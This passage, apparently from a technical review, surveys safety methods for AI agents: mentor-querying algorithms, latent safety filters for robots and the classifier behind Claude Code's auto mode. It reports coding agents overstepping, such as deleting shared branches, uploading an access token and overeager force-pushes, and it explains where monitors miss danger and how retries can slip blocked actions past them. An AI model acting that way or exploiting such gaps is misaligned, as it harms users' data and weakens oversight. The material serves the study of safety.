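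Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for irreversible environments with infinitely many states. They say that the regret bounds from Kosoy and from Maillard and colleagues grow in proportion to the number of states, but Kosoy's formula uses the number of hypotheses, and Kosoy leaves a version based on states to later work.

### How many questions this takes

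Let $n$ be the dimension of the state encoding, meaning how many numbers describe a state. Both the number of questions and the regret grow as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

apart from constants and a logarithm. Dividing by $T$ gives the share of steps on which the agent asks. For a million steps:

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question | Questions | Answering time at 10 seconds each | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
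|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 32,000 | 88 hours | $10^8$ |
| 10 | 53% | 534,000 | 1,480 hours | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 93% | 934,000 | 2,590 hours | $10^{404}$ |

At one step per second, $10^8$ steps take about three years, and $10^{44}$ would take far longer than the age of the universe.

The exponent reflects the number of answers needed to cover a space, which grows with the number of dimensions, as the number of cells in a grid does. The constants left out of the table can matter just as much. One is the diameter of the region the agent visits, raised to the power $n$, so doubling the region's width in ten dimensions can multiply that part of the bound by about 1,000.

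The bound on extra catastrophe risk shrinks equally slowly. It is proportional to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ multiplied by $L$ and by a term that includes $\log T$. With $L = 1$, the simplest policy class and evenly spread states, the bound after a million steps is roughly 0.5 in one dimension and 8 in ten dimensions, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The second figure gives no assurance, because a probability can't exceed 1.

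Irreversibility does not seem to be the cause. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm, for infinite environments where the agent can recover from every error, has the same exponent in its regret bound.

#### Could a better algorithm ask less?

These are upper bounds, so that many questions are enough, but a better algorithm might need far fewer. This algorithm would ask that often, though, because with the recommended settings it asks at random with probability $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ at every step, however familiar the state is. In ten dimensions, that probability is 53 percent.

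Lower bounds would show how much improvement is possible. The impossibility theorem is one, but it applies to mentors of unlimited complexity, so it doesn't show that 53 percent is necessary for a simple mentor. The million abstentions in the 40-sensor problem are necessary only for a learner that is never allowed to be wrong.

In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues also improve on the general exponent in a special case, where states lie on a line and the mentor's policy changes action only a few times along it. Their algorithm divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each interval it visits, and splits an interval in two when the agent has visited it often. The number of questions grows as a power of $T$ whose exponent can be made as close to one half as desired, compared with three quarters for the general method in one dimension.

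This result also has explicit constants, so we can apply it to the robot with the careful mentor. The platform is four metres deep, the mentor's answer changes once, at 60 cm, and $L$ is 10 per metre. Over a million steps, one setting of the algorithm asks at most 253,000 questions and adds at most 4 percentage points to the risk of a fall.

A robot that knew about the mentor's 10 cm margin could rule out a fall with 40 questions. It would divide the platform into 40 strips of 10 cm each and ask once in each strip. This works because no strip contains both a position from which the mentor steps south and one from which the step is fatal. The general algorithm needs thousands of times as many questions because it doesn't know the margin and has to allow for finer detail. Prior knowledge of this kind helps less in higher dimensions. With six quantities instead of one, dividing each into 40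 parts would make about 4 billion cells.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start so the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space one question at a time.

### A distance that tracks danger

The agent only needs to measure how far the current state is from the nearest relevant answer. It doesn't need to know $L$ or see the encoding. Measuring this distance is still demanding, because the distance has to be large whenever copying the answer would be dangerous.

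In an example from Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, they argue, a good encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar. But anyone who could build that encoding would already know where the risk jumps, which is much of what the agent was supposed to learn from the mentor.

A learned encoding might leave out the danger. The CoinRun agent's network apparently did not represent the coin, so it could encode a level with the coin in a new place much like levels the agent had already seen. If a robot's network did not represent shadows, it would encode a shadowed ledge much like a patch of open floor where the mentor had walked straight ahead. The robot would copy the mentor without asking for help, and the proof would not apply.

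Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their method in effect requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, which nobody knows how to build. They can't drop the assumption of local generalisation, because without it a single departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal. The 2024 paper proves that no algorithm can then avoid catastrophe while asking for help less and less often, even with a simple policy class and well-spread inputs.

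### A known class and a safe mentor

The agent must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. A larger class is more likely to contain it but harder to learn. The algorithm's running time also grows in proportion to the length of its list of candidates. For a class with a VC dimension of 10, a million steps and one-dimensional states, the 2024 paper's bound on that length is about $10^{56}$, so a computer could not run the algorithm in this form.

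Both papers assume that the mentor has one fixed policy that depends only on the current state. A mentor who gets tired and answers the same question differently in the afternoon violates this assumption. The environment also has to pause until the mentor answers, as the lava gridworld did after a block.

The guarantee is that the agent will do almost as well as the mentor, so it is only as good as the mentor. If the mentor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, the chance of getting through a million steps without one is less than 1 in 20,000. An agent that performed just as well as this mentor would also be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no safe mentor exists.

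### Pessimism instead of distance

Cohen and Hutter's agent uses a large set of world models instead of a measure of distance. It updates each model's probability as evidence comes in. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold $\beta$, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

Suppose the robot has to choose between a direct route along the ledge and a detour, and values range from 0 to 1:

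| World model | Belief | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor is dry | 70% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The floor is damp | 20% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The floor is icy | 7% | 0 | 0.5 |
| All others | 3% | | |

With $\beta$ at 85 percent, the robot considers only the first two models. The direct route is worth at least 0.7 and the detour at least 0.6, so the robot takes the direct route. With $\beta$ at 95 percent, it must also consider the ice model. The direct route is then worth 0 in the worst case, so the robot takes the detour.

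An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes defers, letting the mentor choose the action. At each step it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and estimates how well the mentor would do in that world. It defers if the mentor's estimated value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is 0, meaning it finds no policy that is safe in every model it considers. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and its chance of deferring approaches zero.

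The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$, the argument uses a copy of the true world model, changed only so that all rewards are 0 forever once $E$ happens. Until then, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can count against the copy. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy stays among the models that the agent considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor.

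Let $w_E$ be the probability that the agent gives to this copy at the start. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

If $w_E$ is one in a million, $\beta$ must be at least 0.99999999 to keep this chance below 1 percent. Letting the mentor act alone at first can help, because the agent then gets evidence for the true model before making its own decisions.

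The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, as they would with a lookup table or a labelled dataset. They only need a set of world models rich enough to include the copy. But the argument applies equally to harmless events, so a very pessimistic robot that has never used a second doorway may refuse to be the first to try it, even if that route is safe and shorter.

The theorem also does not rule out the mentor causing $E$, and it gives no limit on how many times the agent defers before deferring becomes rare. Cohen and Hutter explain that traps make regret bounds impossible in environments as general as theirs. Their agent must update its beliefs over every world model in the set and find the best policy for the worst of them, which is feasible only when the set is very simple.

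## Robots that judge danger from camera images

Blocking an action or asking a mentor helps only while there is still time to avoid the catastrophe. A car moving at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it starts braking 8 metres from a wall, it still hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second. Even a perfectly accurate crash classifier would label this car safe until impact.

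Unlike the catastrophes that Saunders and colleagues chose for their Atari games, this one is not locally avoidable, meaning the car can't prevent it by changing its action only at the last moment. The faster the car is moving, the earlier it needs a warning, and at 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop. The water tank's shield could give early warnings because it was calculated by working backwards from failure through every state of a model. Nobody can do that with camera images, because even a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has more than $10^{118,000}$ possible versions.

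### From an image to a safety value

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, approximate the backward calculation with neural networks. Their latent safety filter has four learned parts:

1. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers $z$, called the latent state. In one experiment the list had 544 numbers.
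2. A world model predicts the next latent state $z'$ from $z$ and an action $a$.
3. A classifier gives each latent state a margin $l(z)$, which is negative if the robot has already failed and positive otherwise. It learns this from labelled images.
4. Another network estimates the safety value $V(z)$, the lowest margin the robot will ever reach from $z$ if it acts as safely as it can.

The safety value satisfies

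$$V(z) = \min\left\{l(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\}.$$

The maximum selects the safest action, and the minimum picks out the worst moment, so a single unavoidable failure makes the value negative. An ordinary value function adds up rewards, which lets many good moments outweigh a bad one.

Before each move, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the action the robot's task policy proposes. If that state's safety value is at or below a threshold, a fallback policy instead chooses the action with the highest safety value.

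Suppose the car decides once a second whether to brake or drive on, and count a car that stops in time as still "far":

| State | Margin $l$ | If it brakes | If it drives on | Safety value $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far: 18 m from the wall | 1 | far | near | 1 |
| Near: 8 m from the wall, at 10 m/s | 1 | crash | crash | −1 |
| Crash | −1 | crash | crash | −1 |

We compute the values by starting with $V = l$ and applying the equation repeatedly. Both actions in "near" lead to a crash, so its value falls to $\min\{1, -1\} = -1$. In "far", braking keeps the value at $\min\{1, \max(1, -1)\} = 1$. If the task policy selects driving on from "far", the filter brakes instead, because the next state has a value of −1. The classifier alone would have allowed the move, because its margin for "near" is 1.

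The equation has a flaw, which is that it doesn't fully determine the value of "far". Braking leads back to the same state, so any number from −1 to 1 would satisfy it. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a discounted version with only one solution:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,l(z) + \gamma \min\left\{l(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\}.$$

The discount weakens warnings of distant crashes. If the margin is 1 until an unavoidable crash and −1 afterwards, the value $n$ steps before the crash is $1 - 2\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this value is positive seven or more steps before the crash, even though the car can no longer avoid it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is negative, and so gives a warning, up to 68 steps before the crash.

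### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. They started the car from 250 states in which it could still avoid a collision. The fallback policy that worked from images avoided a collision from 240 of them, and a policy that received the car's exact position and heading did so from 246.

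In the next test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier reacted only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the unfiltered policy toppled a block in 36 percent, even though it had been penalized for this throughout its training. The filter cut that share to 20 percent and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 percent.

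In the next test, a real robot arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. The task policy had learned from people who lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed so that nothing fell out. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer, probably because the world model had no data on how such bags move.

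The filter can avoid only outcomes its world model can predict, so the training data has to include failures. For the sweets task, the researchers recorded 150 runs with spills. An overseer who won't accept a single catastrophe would need this data to come from a simulator or harmless substitutes.

### Choosing the encoder

A designer can train an encoder from scratch or start from a vision model that somebody else has trained on a large collection of images. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, compared several such models over 50 simulated episodes per task. They either froze the vision model or fine-tuned it, which means that they continued its training along with the filter. A compact version of the model DINOv2 was the most consistent:

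| Task | | No filter | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid puts an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl | steps in failure | 5.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| | task success | 36% | 34% | 44% |
| Car drives around two obstacles | steps in failure | 8.2 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| | task success | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Car reaches a goal among hazards | steps in failure | 61 | 49 | 31 |
| | task success | 100% | 44% | 26% |

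Fine-tuning reduced violations for 16 of the 18 filters tested. In the last task, however, it made most filters so cautious that the car reached its goal less often, but the car still spent many steps in hazards.

A good failure classifier did not guarantee a good filter, because estimating whether a failure has become unavoidable is a different problem from recognising one in an image. Another version of DINOv2 was among the best at recognising failures, but with its fine-tuned filter the humanoid still spent 4.6 steps per episode in failure, hardly better than with no filter.

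### Changing the rule by showing a picture

These filters learn a single, fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user show the robot an image of what it must avoid, such as sweets in one corner of a table. The filter encodes the image and treats every sufficiently similar latent state as a failure. During training, any recorded image can serve as the forbidden one, so the filter learns a safety value that depends on which image it is given.

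In a simulated driving task, the fallback policy kept the car safe for 92 percent of starting states, about the same as a filter trained for a single fixed rule. Agrawal and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that swept objects across a table. They replayed 30 movements toward forbidden regions, and the objects were too close to those regions less than 2 percent of the time. The method handles only rules that resemble images from training. It also needs an extra network, trained on labelled object positions, because similarity between raw latent states predicted danger poorly.

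#### How a conformal threshold works

To decide how similar is too similar, Agrawal and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds from examples. Suppose a person collects 99 pairs of images in which both images show the same failure, and the designer will tolerate missing 10 percent of such matches. The program ranks the pairs from most to least similar and sets the threshold at the similarity of the 90th. If a new pair comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is less similar than the threshold, and is therefore missed, is at most 10 percent.

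This works for any network, however inaccurate, though a bad network leads to a threshold that causes more false alarms. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the calibration examples could have come in any order. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases, so the miss rate may exceed 10 percent for some kinds of failure. It covers only the score that the designer calibrated, which in *AnySafe* is the similarity between images. The step from that similarity to the safety value has no such guarantee.

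Calibrating on failures to a tolerated miss rate $\delta$ requires at least $1/\delta - 1$ recorded failures. An overseer facing 1,000 catastrophic attempts would want a miss rate of 5 in 100,000, which requires at least 19,999 recorded failures.

### Facts that are missing from the image

No encoder can recover what the camera didn't record. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrated this with two cooking tasks.

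In the first experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter that used only a colour camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, which measures heat, the filter lifted it every time. The colour-only filter took control, often well before the wax overheated, but its fallback policy then left the pan on the hotplate because its world model had not learned that lifting the pan would help.

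A simple accuracy test could have hidden how poorly a classifier working from the colour images told safe from unsafe. It was right 87 percent of the time, but mostly because the wax was usually safe. When Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe images equal weight, its accuracy was 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

They partly fixed this without adding a sensor to the finished robot. During training, the world model received colour images but had to predict the infrared ones as well. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though it acted earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures, since it still couldn't measure the heat.

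In the other task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera shows a spill once it happens but not whether one is coming. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only system estimated less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A system that also had a touch sensor made this mistake once.

Kim and colleagues then used 50 recorded spills to set conformal thresholds with a target miss rate of 12 percent. Both systems spilled rice in 7 of 50 new trials, or 14 percent, consistent with the target. With the empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the system with touch allowed 60 percent of pours, but the colour-only system allowed only 18 percent. Because the colour-only system predicted spills poorly, it had to refuse any movement with a predicted spill risk of 2 percent or more, compared with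 24 percent for the system with touch.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

A world model can also be wrong about things that the camera does show. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car whose training data never included one forbidden area. The world model predicted that if the car drove into that area, it would jump to a safe place. A safety value computed from such predictions will be too optimistic.

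Their system, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. It subtracts the randomness that each network already expects, so that a familiar but unpredictable event, such as a bouncing ball, doesn't count as unfamiliar. If $u$ is the remaining disagreement and $\epsilon$ the most that the designer allows, the margin becomes

$$\min\{l(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

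where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. Once $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the margin is negative, as in a known failure. The usual calculation of the safety value then steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations in advance, whereas an alarm alone would only report that it had reached one.

In simulation, an arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. These are the results from 1,000 starting positions:

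| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, randomness not subtracted | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but overrode more than a third of the actions. The cruder measure of disagreement reduced failures slightly further, but mainly by leaving far more runs unfinished. Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, where the tower can fall in many ways that the training data didn't include. They replayed 50 movements that had toppled the tower, and fewer of them toppled it with UNISafe than with the ordinary latent safety filter.

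UNISafe also has a conformal guarantee, which limits how often the system raises a false alarm by treating a familiar situation as unfamiliar. Nobody has examples of every unfamiliar situation, so Seo and colleagues calibrated $\epsilon$ on familiar ones. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit how often the system overlooks a new danger.

### When the world model is confidently wrong

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained UNISafe on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car went 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

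Their own filter measures the world model's errors directly. After each move, it compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one the encoder computes from the new image. It uses recent errors to set a radius $q$, then searches for the lowest safety value within distance $q$ of the next predicted state, rather than using that state's own value. In the slippery zone, the errors rose at once, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

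The radius comes from a method called adaptive conformal inference, which does not assume exchangeability. The designer chooses a target $\alpha$ for the share of errors that may exceed the radius. The program keeps a working value $\alpha_t$ and adjusts it after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The experiments use $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, so an error outside the radius lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius, and an error inside raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one error in five falls outside the radius.

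Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because a very large one would include latent states that match no real situation. They calibrate the cap on recorded runs, which brings exchangeability back in. With the settings for their simulated arm, the theorem guarantees that in at least 95 percent of runs, the share of errors outside the radius is at most

$$0.2 + 0.1 + \frac{17}{T}$$

after $T$ steps. For 100 steps this is 47 percent, and it never falls below 30 percent. The theorem also concerns the size of prediction errors and not the number of accidents, so all the errors outside the radius could come just before a collision. Cao and Bansal say plainly that the filter has no formal safety guarantee. They add that its own interventions can break the exchangeability assumption, if the recorded runs include no similar recoveries.

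The experiments are more encouraging. The researchers compared four filters in 480 replays of recorded movements on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When camera images reached the filters ten steps late, about two-thirds of a second, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best alternative. In a simulated task where the arm had to avoid knocking over a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures when the researchers disturbed the world model's timing or delayed its images, but it often stalled because it classified so many states as unfamiliar. The new filter had more failures than UNISafe but completed the task more often.

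#### Errors that no monitor can detect

Comparing predictions with new images works only if the encoder keeps the relevant information. Suppose it keeps a robot's position but drops its motor's temperature, which rises by 10 percent at every step. The world model can predict each position exactly while the motor burns out. Cao and Bansal's prediction error would stay at zero because neither of the latent states it compares includes the temperature.

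In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) construct a system of this kind and prove that no method that works from the encoder's output can detect the failure. But if the quantities the encoder drops decay on their own, as heat does in a motor that cools faster than it warms, a safe verdict on the latent state also holds for the real robot. This requires the filter to keep one safety margin for errors in the world model and another for how much safety can differ between real states that share a latent state.

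### Safe actions refused because of lost information

If a safe state and a dangerous one have the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike. It can allow both and risk a catastrophe, or block both and cause more false alarms, which can keep a robot from doing its work. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many safe actions a filter blocks this way.

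Two camera images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so they group similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe examples whose cell also contains a dangerous one. Suppose the data looks like this:

| Cell | Safe examples | Dangerous examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 19 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse everything in cells B and C to stop every dangerous example. It therefore refuses at least 40 of the 100 safe examples, so the overlap is 40 percent. In cell B, it refuses 30 safe examples to stop one dangerous one.

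The overlap depends on cell size, and it would be zero if every example had its own cell. It is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size, but it isn't a lower limit for a filter that can distinguish examples within a cell.

In the experiment, a planner pushed a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block in a random place. The filter received camera images along with the ball's position and speed, so it could learn about the block only from the images. If it refused a push, the ball braked. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs, each with a trained classifier and a conformal threshold set for a miss rate of 2 percent:

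| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Misses among dangers caused by the block | Reachable goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 4% |
| World model's own, also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate, trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 7% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 48 percent of runs ended in a collision. The separate encoder therefore prevented most collisions without reducing the share of goals reached. It had slightly more collisions than the other two designs, perhaps because their filters permanently stopped the ball in over 60 percent of runs.

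The world model's encoder kept almost no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The filter using this encoder made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, while the filter using the separate encoder decided correctly in both scenes for 86 percent of the pairs. A world model learns to predict its own next latent state, which it can do well without representing the block.

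All three filters met the 2 percent target, but the first missed 15 percent of the dangers caused by the block. It still met the target because most dangers in the data came from the walls, which it could locate from the ball's position. An overseer who cares about a particular danger would need to calibrate the filter on examples of that danger.

Some needless refusals happen because the classifier learned imperfectly, not because information was lost, and better training might remove them. Even a classifier that received the exact positions of the ball and the block refused 26 percent of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder.

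With stricter targets, the filters refused more safe actions. At a miss rate of 0.2 percent, the filter with the separate encoder refused 28 percent of safe actions, and the one with the world model's own encoder refused 67 percent. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random pushes, but a planner chooses its pushes to reach a goal, so the guarantee doesn't yet cover the actions the filter would judge in use.

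## Coding agents: permission lists and action classifiers

A coding agent is a language model that does software work on a real computer. It reads and edits files, runs commands and contacts other machines, sometimes for hours at a time. People can undo most of what it does, but not everything. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) lists incidents at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a shared server. In other incidents, agents uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to restructure a production database, which holds the live data that a running service depends on.

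Claude Code at first relied on lists of permitted commands and asked a person to approve everything else. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier replaces that person. Abel and colleagues outlined the same step from table to classifier, but their Atari classifier supervised an agent that was still learning, while auto mode supervises a deployed one. A block in Claude Code doesn't change the model's weights, so it has no side effects on learning, and a false alarm results only in lost work. For the same reason, the agent can't drift toward a gap in the classifier over millions of trials, as the Road Runner agent did.

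### What a list can cover

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it edits a file or runs a command. The user can write an allow rule to stop it asking about a certain kind of command, or a deny rule to block a kind of command in every mode. Like a lookup table, a rule always gives the same result for the same command.

No one can list every command, because there are about $10^{39}$ possible strings of just 20 characters. Rules therefore cover groups of commands, and a group broad enough to save the user trouble often includes dangerous commands. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives the example of a standing permission for a file-handling tool, which covers deleting files as well as listing them. A rule that allows any Python program is even broader, since a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

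Many users write such rules anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside the allow rules it knows to be this broad, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. But this requires a list of overly broad rules, and Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Many ordinary tools can start other programs, and new tools keep appearing.

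### What reaches the classifier

Auto mode sorts each proposed action into one of three tiers:

1. **Rules and harmless tools.** The user's remaining rules apply first. A fixed list also allows tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files.
2. **Edits inside the project folder.** These go ahead without a check, because programmers normally keep a history of the project from which they can review and reverse changes.
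3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder go to the classifier.

The classifier is a language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now usually Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic gives it written instructions describing what to block, such as destroying data, sending secrets outside the company, disabling security measures or skipping a required review. Nobody had to label thousands of examples to train it for this job, the way Saunders and colleagues did for Atari, but people still have to write the rules and label the test examples. There were more than 20 such rules in March, and Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation now lists more than 40 kinds of action that the classifier blocks by default.

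The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It leaves out the results because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. Without this information, the classifier can't determine who owns a job that the agent proposes to cancel by number.

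### A second stage that only removes blocks

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions it allows go ahead. If it blocks an action, the second stage examines the same information, reasons step by step, and makes the final decision.

In March, Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user would have approved:

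| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cut the number of false alarms from about 850 to 40. It receives only the actions the first stage has blocked, so it can't catch anything the first stage missed, and it adds a miss whenever it releases a dangerous action. The figures imply that it released about 95 percent of the false alarms and 11 percent of the dangerous actions it reviewed. In Atari, the researchers had only a single threshold to adjust, while here the reasoning in the second stage gives the designer a better tradeoff between false alarms and misses.

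The classifier missed nine of 52 overeager actions, or 17 percent. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9 to 30 percent. If an agent makes ten independent attempts at such actions, the classifier has about a 16 percent chance of stopping them all at the measured miss rate. Across the interval, that chance ranges from 3 to 39 percent.

The true rate could also lie outside that range for other kinds of work. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample omits actions that nobody noticed. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the classifier missed 1.8 percent with the first stage alone and 5.7 percent with both stages.

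### Danger recognised, permission misread

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For instance, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project), and the agent tries a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. The request is related to the force-push, but it doesn't give permission to overwrite anything.

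A step off the loading platform is catastrophic regardless of what anyone has said, but a force-push may be what the user wants, or it may destroy a colleague's work. To judge a force-push, the classifier has to treat the conversation as part of the state and infer from a few informal words how much the user has permitted. Anthropic tried to fix this problem by rewording the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

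Under the current rules, an approval has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch the agent will overwrite. Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to push changes. The classifier looks for these limits in the conversation each time it checks an action. In a long session, though, Claude Code may condense the conversation and drop the message that set the limit.

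Anthropic tells users to write a deny rule when they need a "hard guarantee". *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a customer whose engineers write deny rules for the most dangerous commands and leave the rest to the classifier. A deny rule always blocks the commands it matches, but whoever writes it has to foresee those commands.

### After a block

A blocked agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. A robot wrongly blocked from using its only doorway would be stuck. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user was present, the original version ended the run. The current version keeps the action blocked and lets the agent continue.

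Retries also give an agent several chances to get a blocked action through. If each of three attempts had an independent 17 percent chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43 percent of the time. However, an agent that knows why it was blocked may well choose something safer.

It is hard to tell from the number of blocks how many were justified. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block. It calls this evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent per action, a session of 26 actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

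### People who approve dangerous commands

In March, Anthropic described auto mode as an improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for people who reviewed each action carefully. In August, it published a study suggesting that few people review actions carefully.

A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent:

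| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, so adding the human would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Part of the explanation is approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "approve" without reading after many harmless prompts. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. But even the testers' early rate was very low, so fatigue can't be the main reason.

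Ordinary users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, since most of the commands are harmless, but the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. People may find it easier to judge a plan for a whole task than a single command partway through it.

#### What this means for human labels

The result weakens the earlier experiments' assumption that human decisions define the right answer. In this study, Abel and colleagues' procedure would have labelled 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands as safe, and a classifier trained on those labels would have learned to allow them.

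Anthropic could tell that the testers were wrong only because the researchers had chosen dangerous commands in advance. The standard was still human judgement, but from people who had time to think about each command. A designer who needs labels should get them from people with similar time to think, and shouldn't treat a mid-task approval as evidence of safety. Even in Atari, where the overseers had an easier job, labelling mistakes weakened the Road Runner classifier.

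#### A company testing its own product

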